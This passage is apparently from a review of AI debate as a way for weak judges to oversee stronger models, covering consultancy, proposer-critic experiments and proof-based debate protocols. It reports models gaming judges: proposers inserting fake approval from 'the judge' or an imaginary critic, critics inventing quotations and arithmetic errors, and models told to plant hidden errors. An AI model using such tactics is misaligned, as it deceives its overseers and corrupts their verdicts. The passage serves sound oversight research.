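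The second source of evidence has the most direct support. In the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, judges were right 68% of the time with one assigned consultant, 72% when the researchers averaged separate cases for the two answers, 75% when the judge read those cases together, and 77% with debate. So reading both cases together, without any replies between the speakers, was enough to gain seven of the nine points separating a single consultant from debate. Often one answer has better evidence, and the judge can see this once she has both cases.

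That leaves at most two points for rebuttal, and some of those may come from training, since the debaters had practised against an opponent and the consultants hadn't. Debates with only one round, in which neither debater can respond to the other, were just as accurate as debates with two. Kenton and colleagues also found that extra rounds made no significant difference.

This doesn't show that rebuttal is useless, because the debaters may have been bad at it. In one of Arnesen's sample debates, about why a family in a story is travelling, each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words, in almost the same phrases. A judge who can't read the story learns little from that. Skilled human debaters might do better. In the 2023 study, debate had an advantage with human debaters but not with GPT-4. But the study didn't test double consultancy with people, so we don't know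 how much of that advantage came from the debaters' replies to each other. Rebuttal may also matter more when the judge has all the information and needs someone to point out a faulty step.

The evidence about unopposed false advocacy comes mainly from comparing assigned and open roles. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate's lead was smaller when consultants could argue for the answer they preferred. Kenton and colleagues found that open consultancy did better than open debate on questions about hidden texts. Part of debate's lead over assigned consultancy therefore seems to come from making the consultant defend so many wrong answers. The size of this effect is uncertain because the COVID-19 and climate questions also differed in other ways.

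An opponent may also matter during training, even if its replies don't change many verdicts. Repetition and unsupported claims look weaker next to a case with real quotations, so a debater gains less from using them. This is consistent with the different habits Arnesen's debaters and consultants learned. Letting a consultant choose its side makes false advocacy rarer, but nobody challenges the false cases that remain, and Kenton and colleagues' judges did worst on such cases.

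## Proposer and critic: an attacker without a rival answer

The critic in a proposer-critic debate only has to assess the proposer's answer, not supply a better one. If the answer is a schedule, for example, the critic can report that a speaker is double-booked at ten on Tuesday without finding her another slot. The judge decides only whether the proposer's answer is right.

An attacker in vitaṇḍā has the same freedom, but he loses under the Nyāya rules if he alleges a fault that isn't there. Recent AI experiments omit that penalty, so a critic's honesty depends largely on what it gains by objecting.

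### What a critic gains by objecting

The critic that Elasky and colleagues used can win by agreeing with a correct answer. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments, however, one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposer's reward is *r*, the share of the judge's votes that accept the answer, and the critic's is 1 − *r*.

Suppose a timetable has no clashes and the judge would accept it in all eight votes. A critic that admits this earns nothing. If it complains about tight room changes instead and two votes go against the timetable, it earns 0.25. Now suppose the timetable has the double booking, but the judge would still accept it in six votes if the critic raised no objection. Keeping quiet earns the critic 0.25. Pointing out the clash on Tuesday at ten earns it 1 if all eight votes then go against the timetable.

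In general, let *a* be the share of votes for the answer when the critic concedes, and *b* the share when it objects. Objecting changes the critic's reward from 1 − *a* to 1 − *b*, a gain of *a* − *b*. This formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. A true objection brings a larger reward than a false one only if the judge finds it more convincing, and a false objection that convinces nobody leaves the reward unchanged, because *b* then equals *a*. The critic therefore has a reason to raise any objection that might persuade. Averaging the votes, instead of giving the whole reward to the majority's choice, strengthens the incentive to raise weak objections, since swaying just one vote out of eight adds 0.125 to the reward.

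Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts would remove this incentive, because turning votes against a correct answer would then lower its reward. But someone would have to know the correct answer to assign that reward, and researchers want to use debate for questions nobody knows the answer to.

### When a critic that may agree helps

Elasky and colleagues tested their version on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. Before the speeches began, the critic recorded whether it agreed with the answer, and it couldn't change sides afterwards. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer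 was the consultant.

They measured the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy makes a judge that accepts every answer look better than it is. The F1 score for one class of answers, such as the correct ones, is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of answers the judge rightly puts in that class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

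If 80 of 100 timetables are sound, a judge that accepts all 100 is 80% accurate. Its F1 is 0.89 for sound timetables but 0 for faulty ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. A judge that accepts 76 of the sound timetables and rejects 12 of the 20 faulty ones is 88% accurate, and its macro-F1 is 0.80.

The table compares debate with consultancy. The last column counts wrong answers that the judge accepted, as a share of all tasks.

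| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
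| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Only the first three changes in macro-F1 are statistically significant. On those pairings, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 points, which is a larger drop than it looks because most of the answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 45 of the 120 puzzles wrong. Its judge accepted 22 of those wrong answers after a consultancy and 10 after a debate, and false rejections stayed rare.

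Part of debate's improvement over consultancy is that it avoids the harm consultancy does. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged answers without any speeches, it accepted wrong answers on 16.0% of tasks, slightly less often than after a debate, but rejected correct answers on 21.0%. Debate and consultancy both almost eliminated these wrongful rejections, but consultancy also made the judge accept many more wrong answers.

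The gain on the first pairing also depended on the judge's prompt and size. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through its own test. Under a simpler prompt, the macro-F1 for consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774 while that for debate barely moved, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Under the original prompt, replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters cut the gain to 3.3 points. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. A critic seems to add less as the judge gets better at the task, which makes it more surprising that the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing.

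### A critic worth listening to, and a judge who checks

One of the two conditions Elasky and colleagues use to explain the difference between the pairings is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was true in the three pairings that gained, where the judges' macro-F1 after reading the critic came within 3 points of the critic's own. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing, so those critics had almost no advantage to pass on.

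All five debating models were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved between 60% and 74% of the tasks, but classified between 76% and 91% of answers correctly. This advantage wasn't enough to ensure a gain from debate, since the models in the pairings that gained nothing had it too.

The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. In a programming problem about building a tree, the proposer's program had to detect requests that no tree could satisfy. For a tree with *n* nodes, a certain total can't be less than 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Without the critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, checked the program on the sample inputs and one trivial case and accepted it. After the critic explained the true minimum, the judge made a new test with an impossible total, traced the program through it and saw it fail.

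The gpt-oss judge had a similar opportunity but didn't use it. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right output was 1. The critic correctly identified zero as the failing input but misreported the output as 0. The judge replied with a table in which it claimed that the program handled zero as a special case. The program had no such line, yet the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

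To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the verdict was correct and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three pairings that gained, the judges checked in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. Nobody checked these ratings against human ones, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for small rating errors to explain.

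The two conditions are plausible, but five pairings can't show that both are necessary. Both held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so no pairing tested a good critic with a careless judge. The pairings that gained also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis, and recommend testing whether a critic beats the judge on the intended task before using that critic.

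Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. On the pairings that gained, judges reached the same verdict with or without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases. A second consultant was not an effective substitute for the critic, raising macro-F1 by a non-significant 2.1 points on the larger Qwen pairing and lowering it by 5.6 on the smaller one. In the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, most of debate's advantage came from hearing a case for each answer, but those judges couldn't read the story under discussion. When the judge can already see the problem, a second model seems to help more by checking the first model's answer than by defending its own.

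These critics seldom objected to correct answers, doing so on 0.8–1.7% of puzzles and 3.0–10.7% of programming problems. They endorsed wrong answers more often, on 7–20% of all tasks. The false objections look more like mistakes than tricks. One critic traced a correct program but forgot a line that updated a counter, and when the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

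But nobody had trained these critics to win. One forum commenter complained that the format was just a "scaffolded grader", not adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues conceded that it isn't adversarial and said they also wanted to test zero-sum rewards. The complaint is fair as a point about debate, but a grader that halves the number of wrong answers a judge accepts would still be useful.

### Training a proposer against an adversarial critic

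Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the 1 − *r* reward. A single model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen so it couldn't adapt to the debaters' tactics. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

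They compared debate with training on the judge's verdicts alone, and with a run that rewarded the proposer for matching the known answers. That run shows roughly how much a perfect judge could achieve.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and perfect rewards. The two-point gain is small, and the reported 99.87% probability that debate did better is too high, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The researchers consider it more important that, with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued instead of falling. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays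 near its peak is more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance. The coefficient fell steadily in the runs without a critic. In those runs, the proposer had learned to write approving remarks in the name of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

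One of these solutions was to a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The task was to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 was already typed. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always arrive next and go straight to the top, ignoring the possibilities that the secretary had already typed it or that it would come later. The proposer then added several paragraphs in which "Bob" found no flaws and "the judge" called the logic clean. The real judge accepted the wrong answer.

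A good critic can point out that kind of mistake in a few lines. In another problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression. It worked out a lower limit for one of the quantities and assumed that the quantity could reach it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explained that no positive numbers would bring the quantity to that limit. The judge worked through the algebra at length, confirmed the point and rejected the solution, even though the critic hadn't found the right minimum.

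In this experiment, however, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether every step was. A solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right number, so a judge who accepts the critic's objection may still have to solve the problem to know whether the error affects the answer. That reduces the advantage of checking only one small claim. Rejecting any solution with a serious error would make the judge's job easier, but it would also reject some correct answers.

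Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions from separate attempts, without any critique, and rewarding the one it preferred. The proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This was a preliminary test, and the two sides couldn't attack each other as they would in a symmetric debate. But it suggests that showing the judge a rival answer isn't enough to expose a bad one.

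Debate training was slower and took more compute. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions.

### Rewards that override instructions

Kenton and colleagues tested whether training would correct a proposer that starts out dishonest. They told the model to solve each problem privately, then plant a subtle error that led to a wrong final answer and hide it from the judge. At first the model followed these instructions, sometimes clumsily. One solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, the model stopped following them and gave correct solutions, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the prompt.

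This happened without a critic too, presumably because it is usually easier to convince the judge by solving a problem correctly than by inventing a convincing error. The critic kept the judge reliable and the accuracy high afterwards. The researchers call this a mild test. A model given a prompt instruction to deceive may drop it much more readily than one that learned to deceive during earlier training.

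Instructions to be honest held up no better during training. One version of the critic's prompt called it an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, told it to confirm correct solutions, and described misleading the judge as a failure in that role. Another version asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right. By the end, they behaved the same way under both prompts and rarely conceded, because they were rewarded for objecting.

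Critics learned to make some good objections, pointing out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. But they also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem should be real or complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes but sometimes won a few, as one would expect with a reward averaged over eight votes. In one case, the critic attacked a correct solution for treating a special case inconsistently, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

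Two side experiments suggest that the critics could have been more useful than they were. When the researchers rewarded a critic for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely. So rewarding the critic for correct verdicts isn't an easy fix, even when the right answers are available.

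### Bluffing before a weak judge

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the critic became much less honest. It relied mainly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold type and capitals. Its valid objections were mostly about copying errors.

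Letting the proposer answer the critique helped the weakened judge but made no difference with the normal judge. The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable and most accurate when the proposer had a rebuttal, less so with a critique alone, and least with no critic. With a rebuttal, its results were almost as good as the normal judge's with a critique alone.

Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from later speeches, but their critics hadn't learned to bluff. A reply is probably most useful when the critic has said something false that the judge won't notice unaided. For example, a proposer can easily show that it never wrote a sentence the critic claims to quote. But the rebuttals used dubious rhetorical tactics too, including bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement only a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

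The researchers also told both the proposer and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. As before, the proposer learned to ignore the instruction and tell the truth. Under the same reward, the critic kept making up arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates.

Word limits were the main protection against the runaway critiques of the preliminary runs. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which they stated in the prompt and enforced with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. The proposer's accuracy was similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

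A word limit is a crude substitute for a penalty on false objections. It also restricts a critic that has found a subtle error and needs space to explain it, and it doesn't prevent short lies, such as an invented quotation. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restriction on the players, current models trained this way will exploit the judge by default.

### Does the critic need training?

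Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent experiments in which another team also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems, but with weaker restrictions. The proposer became more accurate. However, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a version with four turns, the critic first called the solution correct, then attacked it in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge resisted for longer but also began to reject more correct answers.

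The proposer was able to improve while the judge got worse because training depends on correct solutions earning more than incorrect ones, even if they usually lose. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, a correct solution still earns four times as much on average. But such a judge would be of little use to an organiser who needs a verdict on one timetable.

Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two results to the choice of model and problems. The other team's model could already solve most of the problems, which they suspect is why that team limited the model's reasoning. The other team blamed its rules, because the critic gained only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong and also had the last word. It suggested having both sides give their final statements simultaneously, or heavily penalising the critic when the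 proposer shows that an objection is spurious. This penalty is close to the Nyāya rule against alleging false faults, and it would raise the same problem of who decides whether an objection is spurious. If the weak judge decides, a persuasive proposer could get the critic penalised for a true objection.

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to leave the critic untrained. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* examined this using best-of-N, a method that generates many responses and selects those that do best with the judge, without changing any model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution. The questions covered programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

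If J(s, c) is the judge's score for solution *s* after critique *c*, a perfect critic picks the *c* that makes the score lowest. A perfect proposer then picks the *s* whose lowest score is highest, written max over *s* of min over *c* of J(s, c). The experiment approximated this by sampling a limited number of solutions and critiques and choosing the best of each. The researchers could vary the two sample sizes separately, so they could distinguish the effect of a better proposer from that of a better critic.

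Without a critic, selecting the programs the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of one at random, barely changed the accuracy of the selected solutions on any of the three kinds of task. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs, and selecting the best rebuttals also added very little.

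Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that training a critic is pointless. With few questions and limited samples, the method can't detect small improvements, and an ordinary critic may have been good enough for these questions. To save money, the researchers also turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. By then the judge had become suspicious. False objections therefore hurt the critic in this setting, even though the rules didn't penalize them.

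Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite view. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic at all. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-N works on one question at a time and so can't learn a trick that works on every question. Such tricks seem to generalize easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical ability. An untrained critic might catch the errors in a single answer but fail against a proposer that has learned, over thousands of training steps, what both the critic and the judge overlook.

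## Prover and checker: asymmetric protocols with proofs

Experiments with trained critics show how a judge copes with the tricks that one proposer happened to learn. A proof can also cover tricks nobody has thought of, provided its assumptions hold. In the main protocols with such proofs, Alice defends an answer by dividing it into smaller claims, and Bob tests them without defending an answer of his own. Much of this work is meant to fix a weakness in the 2018 debate game, which appears when Bob knows Alice is wrong but can't find the error.

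### A flaw that neither side can find

When Alice miscounts the primes up to a million, Bob can count the primes in each half of the range himself, so he always knows which half to dispute. The 2018 proofs assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest debater can always locate an error in this way. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people and found that honest debaters often could not. The dishonest debater could make an "obfuscated argument", in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that a few of the many steps must be false, but neither knows which ones.

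Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that this one isn't. Suppose Alice claims that it is. If the number weren't prime, its smaller factor would be below its square root, so she cuts that range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false. Bob can't tell which, because anyone who could keep picking the right half would soon find the factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. If he guesses each time, his chance of picking the right half twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

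The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob says there must be a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say that about a correct argument too. If an honest debater defends the right answer with a proof that the quick test works, a dishonest opponent could reply that some step is wrong without knowing which. A judge who checks a few steps will find them all correct in the honest argument, and almost certainly in a dishonest one too. The judge will therefore accept false claims if the attacker has to locate the flaw, and reject true ones if the defender has to remove every doubt.

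Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a proof is much easier than finding the factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is some evidence that it is correct. Honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. Two of the honest ones had about thirty steps each with less than half written out, and the largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on such steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

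A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaws are. She picks a related claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues for that claim, then repeats the process. Eventually she either is defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support her answer. Barnes and Christiano believed this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. Their worked examples show that the problem is real but not how common it would be in other subjects.

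### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out all her reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. The honest debater, whether Alice or Bob, needs only slightly more computing time than it takes to carry out the reasoning once, even if the dishonest one has unlimited time. Bob therefore has time to go through every step, so Alice can't hide a flaw in reasoning that she has left out.

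The conference timetable suits this protocol. Alice lists all thousand requirements with the record that satisfies each one, Bob disputes the one for Tuesday at ten, and the organiser checks only that line. Bob gains nothing from an empty objection, because the organiser will find that the line is correct. The protocol also allows cross-examination, in which a debater questions a separate copy of its opponent. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so a false story is harder to keep consistent.

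People don't always agree about a step, so the version of the protocol with the abort rule that Holland and colleagues describe asks Alice for probabilities. If Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, she might estimate a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to many raters and compares their answers with her estimate.

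The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of K, which measures how much the final answer can change when individual judgments change. With K equal to 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the raters have to detect an error as small as 1 in 600, which takes millions of ratings. The researchers presumably chose these constants to make the proof simple, so a practical version might need far fewer ratings.

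A more basic limitation is that Alice may be unable to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers an AI system that has learned shortcuts people can't judge directly. Suppose it solves a problem in a thousand steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another thousand. The full argument then has a million steps. Alice could write only the original thousand steps and expand the one Bob picks, for a total of two thousand, but this works only if Bob can tell which step is wrong. If he can't, all of them have to be expanded, and obfuscation is possible again.

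The same post describes a way for Bob to test whether Alice can do what her argument requires. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the result has a factor in a certain range. A wrong answer would show that she can't. This works only if Bob can invent problems that he knows the answers to and that look just like the real ones, and the post includes a counterexample where he can't. One commenter objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". According to the reply, nobody had yet found a way to make this count against Alice.

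### Putting a probability on every part

In prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw at all. He only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give these rules:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
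2. Alice divides the claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice divides that part in turn, and Bob estimates the new parts. Alice is rewarded if his new estimates contradict his old one in the direction she named.
5. They repeat this until they reach a question simple enough for the judge, whose answer then takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

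Alice's average reward for a round is w × a × (m − p), where p is Bob's earlier estimate for the part, m is the probability that his new estimates imply, and a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". For example, if Bob's earlier estimate was 90%, Alice said "too high" and his new estimates imply 60%, she gains 0.3w on average and Bob loses the same amount. The weight w grows from round to round, so Bob can't profit by lying early and telling the truth later.

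This gives Bob a good reply to an obfuscated argument. Suppose exactly one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. In the simplest case, where the judge can settle any part at once, Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said "too high". To gain on average, she has to know more than Bob does about where the flaw is, so the burden of finding an error moves from the attacker to the defender.

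The proof extends this idea to harder cases by showing that Bob can always give estimates that Alice can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. However, it shows only that such a Bob exists. Constructing him requires the correct answers, which aren't available in practice, so training would have to find him another way. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts into which Alice divides each claim. This factor is about a billion for ten parts and has ninety digits for ninety-nine, so the guarantee is useful only when q is small.

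An honest Alice also needs her division to be stable. A division is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are arranged. The 2025 version defined stability differently, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

To see why stability matters, suppose a true claim depends on a hundred parts all being true. Bob says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He therefore gives each part a probability of 99%, which is only one percentage point too low, but gives the whole claim 0%. Alice can't gain much by challenging any one part, so Bob can lie about the whole claim with little penalty.

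Completeness therefore requires stability, but soundness doesn't. Bob can defend against a false claim however Alice divides it, but true arguments that are delicate fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. They suggest that a computer could check mathematical sub-claims, which tend to be delicate, leaving debate for questions that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence.

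They also advise experimenters to give the debaters different jobs, with one proposing and defending a solution while the other looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. This advice directly supports asymmetric roles, but it comes from a proof, and they haven't tested it by training models.

### Robust claims and fragile ones

Li and colleagues' protocol again lets Bob choose which part to pursue, but it penalises Alice if her claim depends too heavily on any few parts. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining the parts, a sensitivity limit ρ and a number of levels d. Alice divides her claim and says whether each part is true. Bob then either shows that her division exceeds the limit, in which case she loses, or picks a part for her to divide next. At the bottom level, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

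In the opening section's example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that it doesn't support the claim is at least 17 in 66, or slightly more than 1 in 4.

If she says 50, one false paper is enough, and Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50. The table shows the results for a three-level argument in which every level has the same structure.

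| | Alice says 66 of 99 | Alice says 50 of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| False parts needed to make her claim false | 17 | 1 |
| Sensitivity (ρ) | Just under 4 | 50 |
| Bob's chance of hitting a false part | At least 1 in 4 | At least 1 in 50 |
| Chance of exposing her in one run | At least 1 in 64 | At least 1 in 125,000 |
| Independent runs for 99% detection | 293 | About 576,000 |

293 is the smallest number of runs, n, for which the chance of missing Alice every time, (63/64)ⁿ, is no more than 1%. Each run ends with one question for the judge, whereas checking the whole argument would take 99³, or about 970,000, questions. With the limit set at 4, Alice loses as soon as she claims 50 of 99, and Bob never has to look for the false paper.

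ρ is called fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the stability measure in prover-estimator debate. To calculate it, Bob gives each part a weight so that any set of parts whose answers could together overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total of all the weights. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17. Bob then picks parts with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false answers have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, his chance is at least 1/ρᵈ.

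Bob can't gain by raising empty objections. Anyone can check his complaint about sensitivity using the agreed rule and Alice's answers, and if he challenges a true part of her argument, an honest Alice can defend it at every step. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained had no such constraint.

But the protocol rejects a valid timetable. The claim "No speaker is double-booked and every other requirement holds" is false if any one of the thousand requirements fails, so its sensitivity is 1,000. Raising the limit to 1,000 would let Alice make the claim, but Bob would then need about 4,600 random checks for 99% detection, far more than it takes to read the list. Doubly-efficient debate handles the timetable easily because the list is short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano reached much the same conclusion in 2020: debate can establish an argument only if it is small enough to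 search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

### How strong the guarantees are

The guarantee in prover-estimator debate is based on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Alice commits first, and for every strategy she might adopt, Bob has one that can keep her reward low when she is wrong, but he may need a different one for each of hers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob several times for each change to Alice, so that he is close to his best response whenever she learns from a debate.

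Li and colleagues claim the stronger property that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it works best whatever the other does. An honest Alice wins against every Bob, and Bob's random choice of parts has the same minimum chance of success against every Alice. The researchers expect this to make training more stable, which seems likely, though their argument is theoretical. "Dominant" slightly overstates the case for Bob's strategy, because if he happens to know where the flaw is, he does better by going straight to it than by choosing at random.

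The two protocols also differ in how many questions their guarantees cover. Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee. Under its assumptions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at equilibrium. If ε is 1%, she answers more than 95% correctly, but the remaining questions could include the most important ones. Li and colleagues' worst-case guarantee applies to each question separately, so Alice can't safely give wrong answers to a few important questions.

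They also prove that nobody can do much better without further assumptions. Their lower bound applies to any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, with access to people's judgments but not to how they reach them. If each division in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker with an error rate below ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ answers. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 1% error rate, this is 63, compared with the 293 runs above. The bound counts both the judge's answers and those Bob works out himself, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks one step but Bob may have to examine them all.

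### Is the attacker still necessary?

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob only calculates the weights and draws a part at random, which a trusted program could in principle do for the judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) go further in *How to Avoid Debate* and design protocols with no opponent. They object that debate assumes two equally able models, at least one of which is truthful, and that both assumptions may be unrealistic.

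Their main protocols apply to robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change, so the judge can check just a sample of the answers. The prover first commits to its answers by sending a kind of mathematical fingerprint of them, so it can't alter them after learning which ones the judge will check. If up to a fraction ε of the answers can change without affecting the result, the most efficient version needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε.

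No protocol of this kind can work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all unless an opponent points out the false one. So an attacker is most useful when it can find a flaw that random checks would probably miss, as in the timetable. When neither side knows where the flaw is and the argument is robust, most of the protection comes from random checks. Chen and colleagues also require the whole computation to be set out in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice divide her claim as the debate proceeds.

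### Reliable answers and an agreed rule

All the protocols ultimately rely on human answers, and Li and colleagues' proof that an honest Alice always wins assumes that those answers are never wrong. If the judge made random mistakes on 1% of questions, an honest Alice who had to win all 293 runs would succeed only about 5% of the time. She would lose about three runs on average and a dishonest Alice at least seven, so the judge could allow a few losses. But telling the two apart reliably would take more runs, and this approach works only if the mistakes are random.

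Consistent human mistakes are more dangerous than random ones, because Alice writes the sub-claims and can steer the debate towards questions that people tend to get wrong. Asking several people or rephrasing the question, as Chen and colleagues suggest, reduces random errors but does little about a mistake that everyone shares. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed incorrect human answers as an open problem, and the later guarantees still depend on the judge's answers being correct.

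Li and colleagues also require the rule for combining the parts to give the correct conclusion whenever the answers to the parts are correct, and to be easy for people to verify. The rule "believe what most sound papers support" is simple, but journals tend to prefer positive results, so most sound papers on a question can support a false claim. Alice could then answer truthfully about every paper and still win with the wrong conclusion.

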